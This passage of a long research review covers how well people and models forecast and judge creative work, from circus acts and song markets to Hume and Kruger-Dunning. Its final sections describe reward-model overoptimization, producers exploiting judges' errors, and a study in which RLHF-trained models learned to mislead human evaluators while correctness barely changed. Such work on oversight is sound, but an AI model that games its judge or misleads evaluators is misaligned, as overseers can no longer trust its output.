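Still, people face a demand like the essay's at work. Mueller and colleagues point out that journals, companies and universities praise creativity and then ask their gatekeepers to find the single best option. If that request makes people wary of novelty, it could contribute to what the circus managers did. Asking for the "best" ideas also led Rietzschel's students to choose less original ones, though unconscious bias isn't needed to explain that.

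### Theatre projects that experts would have refused

A manager can avoid forecasting what the public will like by letting members of the public fund projects themselves. Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared the judgments of crowds and experts on proposed theatre projects, a field where one might expect the two to disagree. They had a panel of national experts assess projects that had sought money on the largest crowdfunding site.

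The experts and the crowd agreed to a significant extent about what to fund. When they disagreed, the crowd was usually willing to fund something the experts would have refused. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in outcomes between funded projects that only the crowd had backed and those that both groups favoured, so the experts' extra caution does not seem to have helped them choose better projects.

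That conclusion only covers projects that went ahead. Projects that the experts liked but the crowd refused got no money from the site, so there was usually no result to compare, and we can't count the good projects that the crowd missed. Some backers of a small theatre company are probably also friends of the cast and would have paid for whatever the company proposed.

Crowdfunding backers also have an easier task than Berg's laypeople. The laypeople had to predict how the public would respond to a circus act, which requires some idea of other people's taste. A backer only has to know whether she wants to see the play. Adding up the backers' decisions then gives a forecast. This suggests that people who use test audiences could ask each person whether she would buy the work, and base their forecast on the combined answers.

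### Forty-eight songs in eight separate markets

All these studies treat the audience's response as a property of the work. In a real market, people also influence one another. They listen to what is already popular, so a song that gets ahead early may stay ahead. Measuring this effect would require releasing the same songs separately to several similar audiences, each unaware of the others.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran two experiments on a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a site popular with American teenagers.

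One-fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experiment randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who couldn't see download counts. This share reflects the song's appeal to this audience more than its musical merit.

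In all eight worlds, showing download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular than they were among people who chose alone. It also led to different hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. The second experiment showed them in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, and both effects were stronger. The participants also differed, with women and girls making up 36% in the first experiment and 74% in the second, but Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect on the findings.

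Each world in the first experiment produced only about 830 downloads, an average of 17 per song, so the worlds would have ranked the songs somewhat differently by chance even if nobody had looked at the counts. Salganik and colleagues estimated this chance variation by randomly splitting the people who chose alone into halves a thousand times and measuring how much the halves differed. The worlds with visible counts differed from one another significantly more than the halves did.

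The counts may have mainly steered people towards certain songs without changing their opinions of the songs. The median visitor listened to only one song, so a good song near the bottom of the sorted list may have failed because few people played it. Forecasting a book's sales is difficult for the same reason if most readers never open it.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false impression came true over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the best songs eventually recovered.

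Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because of limits on what anyone could predict, rather than because of incompetence. They call this a conjecture, and no experts made forecasts in their experiment. Berg's circus study doesn't contradict it, because each viewer saw one randomly assigned act, so no act could build on an early lead. His creators were forecasting something close to an act's appeal independent of other people's choices, which should be easier to predict than sales.

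Forecasters can also learn the wrong lessons from lucky successes. Creators in the circus study lost their advantage over managers if their earlier poor ideas had succeeded anyway. This finding explains the loss better than INSEAD Knowledge's broader account of overconfidence among creators with many past successes. A performer whose weak act became a hit has good reason to believe that the public likes acts of that kind. Markets with strong social influence will produce many such misleading hits.

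### How well the best possible forecaster could do

Luck limits how accurate a forecaster can be, just as a noisy yardstick limits how accurate a judge can appear. Suppose luck explains half the variation in how successful works are, and the rest depends on things a forecaster could in principle know before release. The best possible forecaster would know all of those things but nothing about the luck. Her forecasts would correlate with the outcomes at √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.71, and she would pick the more successful of two works about 75% of the time. Luck would cause all of her wrong picks.

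The table shows how this limit changes with luck's share. The last column gives the expected success of the work a forecaster picks as the most promising of ten, in standard deviations above the average work.

| Share of variation due to luck | Best possible correlation | Pairs forecast correctly | Success of the best pick from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.54 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 83% | 1.33 |
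| 50% | 0.71 | 75% | 1.09 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 60% | 0.49 |

A real forecaster falls short of these figures. If her forecasts correlate 0.5 with the predictable half of the variation in success, they correlate only 0.35 with success itself, and she ranks about 62% of pairs correctly. That is a modest improvement on the 50% expected from a coin toss, but it is about half the improvement possible, since even the best forecaster could rank only 75% correctly.

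Forecasts with a low success rate can still be worth a lot of money, because hits sell far more than other works. The arithmetic assumes a bell curve, which fits sales better on a scale of multiples, where going from 1,000 copies to 4,000 counts the same as going from 4,000 to 16,000. If one standard deviation is a fourfold increase in sales, the best forecaster's pick from ten manuscripts would typically sell about four and a half times as many copies as a typical manuscript. The weaker forecaster's pick would sell about twice as many, although she is right about only 62% of pairs.

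Nobody knows how much of a film's or novel's success is luck, because we can't release it eight times. Accurate past forecasts set an upper limit, though. If someone consistently picks the more successful work in 80% of randomly chosen pairs, her forecasts correlate 0.81 with success, so luck can explain at most about 35% of the variation. Poor forecasts don't set a lower limit. If all the producers in a business are right 60% of the time, success may be mostly luck, or the producers may all be missing the same thing, as the circus managers seem to have done with novel acts.

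Luck's share of readers' votes in the Reddit study of short fiction could be well above 40%. The study's best judge was right on 78% of pairs, which would limit luck's share to about 40% if the test had included close pairs, but it left them out.

### Predicting success from the words

That study is also one of the clearest tests of whether software can predict success from a text alone, since its judges saw only the stories. For films, *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025) reports that language models can significantly outperform simpler baseline methods at predicting popularity from a film's metadata, the descriptive information in its catalogue entry. The paper uses data from a working service and proposes using the models to score the many titles added each week before enough people have watched them.

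The models make these forecasts from descriptions, not scripts. A catalogue entry can indicate the kind of film, and audience size varies a great deal between kinds. A studio choosing between two thrillers with similar budgets has a harder problem. Beating simple baselines also doesn't show that the models would beat the studio's own buyers.

Earlier software predicted how creative people would find an idea, rather than whether it would succeed. In work described by Columbia Business School, Netzer and Toubia used text mining to break thousands of ideas into their ingredients and measure how often those ingredients occur together. In an omelette, for example, eggs and cheese are a familiar combination, while eggs and mint are a more novel one. This let them measure the balance between the familiar and the novel in each idea.

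The music itself seems to be of little help in predicting which songs will succeed. *Predicting Music Track Popularity by Convolutional Neural Networks on Spotify Features* (2025) reviews earlier research in which audio features had a modest effect on popularity, while adding social media data made predictions significantly better. That fits the music market experiment, where a song's early downloads helped determine its later popularity. But social media activity partly reflects how a song is already doing, so a label that has to decide before release can't use it.

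Language models also have trouble turning their understanding of a text into a number. In *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025), models did poorly when asked directly how popular a hashtag would become. They were more useful when they wrote out their reasoning about things like its topic and target audience, and a much smaller program used that reasoning to forecast the number. The smaller program had been trained on hashtags whose popularity was known, so it had learned the scale that the language models lacked. Gong and colleagues' untrained models had similar trouble with journal tiers.

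### Do models share the public's taste?

A model asked whether a film is good may answer as a critic would. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested this by having eight models choose between pairs of films from a list of 200. When an acclaimed film that few people had seen was paired with a commercial hit without critical recognition, the larger models chose the acclaimed film 77.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 87.8% (GPT-5.4) of the time, and the smaller models did so 65.6% to 77.1%. *Spirited Away*, which was both acclaimed and popular, ranked near the top, as did *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, while *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* ranked near the bottom.

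This result measures the models' preferences, not their forecasts, and the models might still correctly identify *Cars 2* as the film that sold more tickets. Their training data also includes critics' reviews of these films, which wouldn't exist for an unreleased film. So the result doesn't show that models would forecast badly, but it is a good reason to ask them which of two works more people will watch, rather than which is better, and to check their answers against real audiences.

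### Comparing models with human forecasters

Researchers have compared models with skilled human forecasters more thoroughly on public events than on creative works. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used questions from two quarters of a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a perfect score is 0. The best models of mid-2025 appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of people with good records in earlier tournaments.

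We can't assume this ranking holds for films and songs. Newer models may have closed the gap, and political and economic questions come with news, polls and base rates that an unpublished novel lacks. Managers in the circus study were also no better than the public, so matching the average professional may be a low standard in some creative fields.

A fair contest would need precautions against copying. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have seen human forecasts in its training data or through its search tool, and can then match the humans by repeating them, which makes the comparison circular. The paper proposes giving the model the crowd's forecast openly and measuring how much the model improves on it. For films, the budget, the cast and the number of cinemas that have booked the film can stand in for the crowd's forecast, since each reflects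 somebody's belief that the film will do well. A model with that information should get credit only for what it adds. The films must also come out after the model's training data ends, because otherwise that data may include their results.

A forecast can also come true because somebody acted on it. *Against Opacity* (2025) describes this in online advertising. If the platform's software predicts that few people will click on an advertisement, the platform charges more to show it and probably shows it less, so the campaign is likely to fail however good the advertisement is. A publisher also influences the outcome when she gives a large marketing budget to the novels she expects to sell. Her record would look good even if she had chosen those novels at random, because the marketing would sell some of them. To find out whether she can forecast, she would have to give a few randomly chosen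 novels the same budget as her favourites and compare the sales.

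## Choosing the judge, and whether critics must be able to produce

People have long disputed whether a critic must be able to do what she criticises, and the answer matters to anyone hiring an editor, appointing a panel or picking a judge model. The circus study gives some support to using makers as judges, because working creators forecast the success of other people's acts better than managers did. But most of those managers had once been creators themselves, and in the word game, the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's.

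### Taste without craft

In *Life of Johnson*, James Boswell recalls telling the critic Samuel Johnson in June 1763 about a pamphlet that Boswell and two friends had written against a tragedy called *Elvira*. One of the friends, Dempster, had come to think they hardly had a right to abuse the play, because they could not write one nearly as good, bad as it was. Johnson thought this was poor reasoning. He said a man may scold a carpenter for a bad table without being able to make one, because "It is not your trade to make tables."

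Johnson was defending the right to criticise, which is different from the ability to criticise well. His example makes the ability look easy because the owner of a table discovers faults, such as a wobble, by using it. He is less likely to notice a joint that will fail in ten years, though another carpenter might spot it at once. Similarly, a theatre audience knows when it is bored but may not know which scene to cut.

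Johnson was a poet himself, but his verdicts were still open to dispute. On the same evening he denied that Thomas Gray was a first-rate poet, an opinion Boswell believed most people of taste would reject.

A few years earlier, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume had named five things that qualify a critic: good sense, a delicate perception of small differences, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. He did not include being able to write or paint. He took the joint verdict of people with these five qualities as the true standard of beauty. By practice he mostly meant looking at many works of one kind, and at an important work more than once. He thought people acquire skill in judging "by the same means" as skill in making, so a critic needs training in judging works rather than in making them.

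Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men judge a wine correctly without needing to know how to make it. Both find the wine good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Finding the key settles the dispute in the story, but no similar discovery can settle a dispute about a poem. Hume asked how people could tell real critics from pretenders and admitted that the question was embarrassing. He answered that this is a question of fact, which people have to argue out as they do other disputed facts. He also suggested confronting a bad critic with a principle the critic already accepts in other works, then showing that it applies to the work in dispute.

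He wrote that a mixture of small ingredients tests a palate, but strong flavours don't. This is still a good rule for testing judges. For a judge of prose, the equivalent test is choosing between two good drafts.

### The case that judging takes the same skill

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued the opposite, that the skills that make someone competent are often the ones needed to recognise competence in oneself or others. Their main example is grammar, since a person who doesn't know the rules can neither reliably write a correct sentence nor see the mistake in someone else's. They also cited earlier research in which novice tennis players were worse than experts at telling whether particular attempts had succeeded.

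Kruger and Dunning gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar, then asked them to rate their own ability as a percentile, where 50 is average. The table shows results for the students who scored in the bottom quarter of each test.

| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile, bottom quarter | Their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 |

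These figures are weak evidence about whether critics must be able to produce, because both tests measured judging. In the humor test, students rated 30 jokes from 1 to 11 but didn't write any themselves, and Kruger and Dunning scored the students by how closely their ratings followed those of professional comedians. In the grammar test, students decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct and, if not, picked one of four rewordings. The table therefore shows that people who judge badly don't realize that they do.

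In Kruger and Dunning's study, eight comedians rated the jokes, and their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.72. That implies that two comedians' ratings correlated at only about 0.24 on average. By Dunlap's formula, two comedians would agree on the funnier of two random jokes about 58% of the time. One comedian's ratings had almost no relation to the others' (an average correlation of 0.09), and Kruger and Dunning dropped that comedian from the panel. The dropped comedian may have judged jokes badly or may just have had unusual taste, but someone who hired a single professional to pick jokes could have ended up with that one.

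A follow-up to the grammar test is more relevant to the question. Several weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter each graded five tests that other students had taken. The top students' grades correlated 0.66 with the real scores, and the bottom students' grades correlated 0.37. On each 20-question test, the top students' grades were off by an average of 1.8 questions and the bottom students' by 3.5.

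Marking a grammar test without an answer key means taking it again, so the result is close to inevitable. Suppose a grader accepts every answer that matches her own, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong options. If she is right with probability *p*, each extra correct answer on the test in front of her raises the grade she gives, on average, by

p − (1 − p)/4

The top students had answered 82% of the questions correctly, so this comes to 0.78 of a mark. The bottom students had answered 46% correctly, so a real difference of one mark between two tests would look to them like a third of a mark.

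In grammar, producing a correct sentence takes little more than knowing which sentence is correct. Singing also requires physical ability, so a person with damaged vocal cords can still have an excellent ear, though a tone-deaf person will both sing and judge badly. Kruger and Dunning's argument is therefore strongest where the hard part is knowing what is right, and weakens as more of the difficulty lies in doing it or thinking of it in the first place.

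### What survives the statistical objection

Kruger and Dunning anticipated one objection to the numbers in the table. People's estimates of their ability are only loosely related to their actual ability, so those who score very low will tend, for purely statistical reasons, to give estimates closer to the middle. They replied that if this fully explained the numbers, the best students' estimates would have been as far off as the worst students', and they were not.

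The reply overlooks the students' general optimism, a point that Krueger and Mueller made in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002). The humour results are enough to show how the two effects combine. On average, the students put themselves at the 66th percentile. The reported statistics imply that their estimates had a standard deviation of about 18.4 points, while true percentiles have one of about 28.9. The estimates correlated 0.39 with actual scores, so the straight line that best predicts them has a slope of

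0.39 × 18.4/28.9 ≈ 0.25

For a student at the 12th percentile, the line predicts an estimate of

66 + 0.25 × (12 − 50) ≈ 57

The actual figure was 58. A student at the 88th percentile would estimate about 75, which is 13 points too low, while the student at the 12th is 45 points too high. Imprecise self-knowledge alone would make both of them wrong by about 29 points, and a general optimism of 16 points adds to the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. The estimates of the worst judges of humour can be explained without any special blindness, because they fall on the same line as everyone else's.

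People's ratings of their own ability rise only slightly with their actual ability, however. Students 76 percentile points apart in their ability to recognise a good joke rated their own ability only about 19 points apart. A prospective judge's confidence in her own taste is therefore poor evidence of it, whether she is skilled or not.

The grading result also still stands, since it compares people's marks for others' work and doesn't involve their opinions of themselves. It is based on 36 people and only just reached statistical significance.

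Kruger and Dunning's last experiment is the best evidence that learning to do something improves judging it. They gave 140 students a test of ten logic puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule. A random half then got about ten minutes of training, while the others did something unrelated. Afterwards, all the students went back through their own answers and marked the ones they thought were right. The training helped students see the limits of their ability. Because the groups were random, neither imprecise self-knowledge nor optimism can explain this effect. But checking a logic puzzle, like marking a grammar test, still means solving it again.

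### Fluent without practising

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a level of expertise between the outsider's and the practitioner's, which they called interactional expertise. People who have it can speak a field's language fluently and discuss its problems with practitioners, but cannot do the work. They acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long time. Specialist journalists, long-serving editors and managers of technical projects may have it to some degree.

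Collins, Evans and their colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game. A practitioner sends questions to two people she can't see and tries to work out which is a fellow practitioner and which is pretending to be one. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing physics, and when physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a physicist's, they could not reliably tell the two apart. In other games, colour-blind people passed well as people with normal colour vision, since they had heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch, who seldom hear anyone discuss it, did badly at pretending to have it.

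Passing this test shows that someone knows what practitioners would say, but a judge has to assess work that practitioners haven't yet discussed. The colour-blind player can talk convincingly about red and green but would struggle to sort unlabelled paint samples. Fluency may therefore be enough for an editor who has to understand specialists' reasons, ask them the right questions and notice outdated arguments. It doesn't guarantee that she sees what they see in a new manuscript. Only a trial on unlabelled work could show whether she does.

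### Do better producers judge better?

The direct way to test whether critics must be able to produce is to measure both abilities in the same people. The psychologist Paul Silvia came close to this in *Discernment and Creativity* (2008). He asked young adults to think of creative ideas in response to simple prompts and pick their best ones. He then compared their picks with other people's ratings. Unlike Rietzschel's brainstormers, they chose fairly well. People high in openness to experience, a personality trait associated with creativity, tended to have better ideas and to pick their best ones more accurately.

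This supports a mild version of Kruger and Dunning's view, but each person chose from her own list. A list with one excellent idea among several ordinary ones is easier to choose from than a list of uniformly dull ones, so better producers could look like better judges even if they were no better at judging. Giving everyone the same pool of strangers' ideas would remove this problem.

Even a real link between the two abilities would make producing a poor way to select judges. Suppose producing and judging correlate at 0.3 across people. The best producer of ten candidates stands about 1.54 standard deviations above the average producer, so she can be expected to judge

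0.3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.46

standard deviations better than the average candidate. If the employer instead gave all ten a test of judging that correlated 0.7 with their true judging ability, the winner's expected lead would be about 1.08. Testing what she wants to buy gets her more than twice as much.

In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the average ratings of poets and students would agree on which of two random poems is better only about 57% of the time. The poets had presumably also read far more poetry than the students, so the difference could come from either writing poetry or reading it. A third panel of devoted poetry readers who had never written any would show whether Hume's kind of practice is enough to make people judge as poets do.

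### Wine judges and the balance beam

Professionals don't always judge consistently either. Robert Hodgson, a statistician and winemaker, tested the judges at a large American wine competition by serving them the same wine several times from the same bottle without telling them (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008). Only a small minority kept their scores for it within a single medal range. The judges who were most consistent in one year were unremarkable in others, so their consistency had probably been luck.

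His method needs no yardstick for quality, which makes it valuable in open-ended domains. Inconsistency limits how closely a judge's scores can track true quality, so an employer can rule out a very inconsistent judge without knowing which pieces were good, though a consistent judge may still be biased.

Gymnastics provides the best evidence that having done something helps people judge it. In *Gymnastic Judges Benefit From Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts* (2012), Alexandra Pizzera had qualified judges assess videos of a skill on the balance beam. Those who could perform the skill judged it more accurately than those who could not. All were trained judges, so the advantage wasn't simply that of experts over the public. But the judges weren't randomly assigned to learn the skill, so those who could perform it may have differed in other ways, such as how many hours they had spent watching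 the beam at close range.

Experience of performing may help more in judging fast movements than in judging writing. The judge has about a second to see an angle, and knowing from experience how the movement unfolds may tell her where to look, whereas a reader can reread a paragraph as often as she likes.

### A weaker model judging a stronger one

The dispute has a parallel in AI, where developers would like weaker models, which they can trust more, to check stronger ones. Davidson and colleagues cite a finding that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own. It comes from *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which tested whether models could pick their own answer out of several. The models showed no general ability to do so. They tended to pick whichever answer seemed best, and different models tended to agree about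 whose answers were best.

That makes the preference more credible than a single model's opinion, but models trained on similar text can agree for bad reasons. The finding also concerns which of several models is better overall, while a supervisor often needs to make a finer distinction between two answers from the same strong model.

On factual questions, a judge can be useful even when it couldn't have given the answer itself, as Davidson and colleagues' figures show. Suppose two friends disagree about a basketball score from 2013 and one of them is right. GPT-5.4 could state such a score only half the time. But if it checks each friend's claim separately, and its two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the true claim about 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither. So when it accepts just one claim, that claim is true about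 97% of the time.

The evidence on smaller models is less reassuring. Companies often make a small model by distillation, training it to imitate a large one. Davidson and colleagues found that distilled models had lost more of their ability to state facts than to check them. When checking, they had mostly kept the ability to accept true statements but had lost more of the ability to reject false ones. The smallest GPT-5.4 model declined to answer most questions on thinly covered topics, but it abstained less when asked to check someone else's answer. A judge that accepts answers too readily and doesn't abstain when it should is badly suited to supervising a more capable producer.

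There is less evidence about work without clear right answers. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones, but on questions with known answers. The closest test on prose is in the Reddit study, where a small model trained on readers' votes was slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at choosing among stories by larger models, though Claude is almost certainly the better writer. This suggests that feedback from readers helps a judge of fiction more than the ability to write it does.

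### Whom to ask, and for what record

A skilled judge who doesn't produce such work is enough when the work succeeds or fails by its effect on the people who use it. Readers can judge whether a thriller grips them, and diners whether a dish tastes good. These judges should resemble the intended audience, because some differences in taste don't mean that anyone is wrong. Hume gave the example of a reader who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. If a publisher of books for teenagers relies on a panel of fifty-year-old critics, even their careful judgements may not show whether teenagers will like the books.

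When users can't see the faults, as with a table's joints, a research plan's controls or a training programme for an injured knee, the employer needs a judge with inside knowledge. That person should have done the work or spent years among people who do. Having done the work helps a judge most where knowing what is right is nearly the same as being able to do it, as in grammar, and where events move too quickly for an untrained eye. Berg's laboratory experiment suggests that even a few minutes of inventing ideas might help people pick out a good idea that is also novel.

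In either case, a record of past judgements is better evidence than a portfolio. The record should include the pieces the candidate rejected, and she should have made her choices without knowing the creators' names or how well the work had done. The pieces should also be about as good, and as close together in quality, as the ones she will have to judge.

A judge's record has to be long to distinguish skill from luck. A judge who picks the better piece 65% of the time in the long run needs about 70 pairs to have an 80% chance of outscoring 95% of guessers. At 60%, she needs more than 150. Few editors or investors have a record that long, so an employer may have to create one by paying candidates to judge old submissions whose outcomes the employer knows but the candidates don't.

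She should also test the winner again on new pairs. If ten people who are only guessing each judge 20 pairs, the best of them will typically get 13 or 14 right, and that 65% to 70% can look like skill. With little extra work, she could also mix in a few of the earlier pieces unannounced, as Hodgson did with the wine, to see whether the winner gives them the same marks twice.

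## Judging work that was selected or trained to please the judge

In most of the studies so far, the work was not made to please the judge who assessed it. But when someone searches hundreds of drafts for the one a judge likes best, or trains a producer on her approval, she is more likely to see work she wrongly admires, because the process favors whatever she likes, whether or not it is good. Chatbots that flatter people who ask for advice are one example. A judge's accuracy on ordinary drafts can therefore be a poor guide to her accuracy on work produced this way.

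### Why the winner is overrated

Consider again the writer whose drafts average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and suppose a judge's marks correlate 0.7 with true quality. Each mark is the draft's true quality plus an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with the quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a piece with a given mark. When quality and errors both follow bell curves, it is

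average + (mark − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction is the square of the correlation, here 0.49, so a draft she marks 20 points above average is really only about 10 points above it. If she picks the best of four drafts, she will on average give it 75 when it is worth 67. If she picks the best of 100, she will on average give it 96 when it is worth 78. The longer search finds a better draft but also raises her overestimate from 8 points to 18.

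This overestimate matters mainly when she compares the mark with a fixed standard. A publisher who prints only stories she marks above 85 would print the story that is really a 78, and would be more likely to print a poor writer's story if it was the best of 100 drafts. If she knows how accurate her marks are, she can correct for this by moving each one about halfway back towards the average.

### One bad draft in a hundred

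If all errors were like this, more searching would always help. But suppose one draft in 100 has a quality of only 20 and some feature that makes the judge rank it above everything else. It might be a moving final paragraph attached to a story that makes no sense. The chance of meeting at least one such draft among N is

1 − 0.99^N

which is 4% for four drafts and 63% for 100. The last column of the table shows the average quality of her pick when such drafts are in the pool.

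| Drafts searched | Her mark for the pick, ordinary errors only | Its true quality, ordinary errors only | Chance of at least one bad draft she loves | True quality of the pick with such drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1% | 60 |
| 4 | 75 | 67 | 4% | 65 |
| 8 | 80 | 70 | 8% | 66 |
| 16 | 85 | 72 | 15% | 65 |
| 100 | 96 | 78 | 63% | 41 |

The judge's picks are best when she chooses from seven or eight drafts. With about 32, she does no better than picking at random, and with 100 she does far worse.

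Testing her judgement on random pairs of drafts would hardly reveal the problem. She is right on 74.7% of random pairs without a bad draft. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so her accuracy across all pairs is still about 73.2%, and detecting the difference would take thousands of pairs. Testing her on the drafts she ranks highest would reveal the problem much sooner.

### Searching too hard against a learned judge

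Gao and colleagues measured this effect in reward models, which are judge models trained to predict people's preferences. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. Then they had a language model write many answers to each prompt, kept the one a small judge scored highest, and checked how the large judge scored it.

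As the search grew, the small judge's score for the winner kept climbing, while the large judge's score rose and then fell. The large judge's score, measured from the average answer, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from what the producer normally writes. For the best of N answers, d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows slowly, from 0.8 for the best of four to 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constant α sets how fast selection helps at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the selected answer is worse than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still held for searches of up to 60,000.

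They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small judges had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, a judge may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then favour answers that are far too long. Larger judges were less prone to this. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger producer started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

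The experiment treated the large judge as correct, so it measured only the small judges' errors in copying it. People who train a judge also make mistakes, which can widen the gap. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the formula might fail for models that could.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the amount of training data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model selection as choosing among random draws from a bell curve with the help of past comparisons, much like the arithmetic above, and prove that

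gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the limit on d², M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so searching harder than the judge's training supports does not raise it. More training raises the ceiling only slowly. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

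Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people and small judges with up to 4 billion parameters, which chose from up to 8,192 answers. Each small judge's best true score grew roughly as the formula predicts, even when random noise had reversed a third of the training verdicts. For the smallest judges, growth with the plain logarithm of M fitted almost equally well, so the results are better evidence that growth is very slow than of its exact form. The proof also assumes the best possible use of the data, so it doesn't predict how far the true score of a real judge's choices falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

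### Training a writer against a rubric

A developer can also train the producer to write what the judge likes. Motwani and colleagues, whose small models could pick out the better of their own stories, tested whether such judgements could improve the writing. In each round of training, the model writes several stories for a prompt, a judge scores them, and the training makes stories like the high-scoring ones more likely.

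With a fixed rubric, the training score rose to near its maximum. Meanwhile, when GPT-5.2 compared the trained model's stories with the original model's, the trained model's win rate settled at about 55% to 65% within a few hundred rounds. The trained model also repeated phrases more often, and a few of its stories contained stray non-English fragments.

Motwani and colleagues had the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time instead of scoring them against the whole rubric. They also started with one criterion and added another every 100 rounds, giving the newest half the weight and dividing the rest among the older ones. They chose 100 rounds because models trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on it, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about round 100 and then declined.

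With both changes, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 rounds. The professional annotators preferred this model's stories 70.5% of the time. The researchers also applied the method to HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with its own rubric. HealthBench's consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals validated. The table shows how much each change contributed.

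| Training signal | Fiction: wins against the original model | HealthBench: improvement | HealthBench consensus subset: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairs | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Criteria added over time, scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria added over time, pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

In fiction, most of the gain came from comparing pairs, and adding criteria helped only when combined with those comparisons. On the health conversations, most of the gain came from adding criteria. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criteria involved. A judge can tell directly whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, so comparing two replies adds little, but a plot's clarity is hard to score without another story for comparison.

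The human annotators compared the new model only with the original one, so the finding that it beats fixed-rubric training relies on judge models alone. The health result needs more caution, because the researchers built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics. The model was therefore trained on a version of the standard later used to score it, and a higher score may not mean better advice for patients.

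Motwani and colleagues also prove that a small training step raises average quality in proportion to the judge's current advantage over the producer. That advantage can disappear during training if the producer's stories become too alike for choosing to matter, or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the producer finds stories that exploit the judge's mistakes, the advantage turns negative and further training makes the work worse. A judge that passed a test before training may therefore need retesting on the trained producer's work.

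### Training on human approval

The judges in these experiments were models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when a producer is gaming them. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model to please a judge that has learned from people's ratings.

They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two judges, one trained on people's verdicts on this task and one trained on chatbot users' votes on general conversations. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a judge, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how people checked programs in a pilot study. Passing those tests correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost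 as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' correctness barely changed.

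| | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge trained on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
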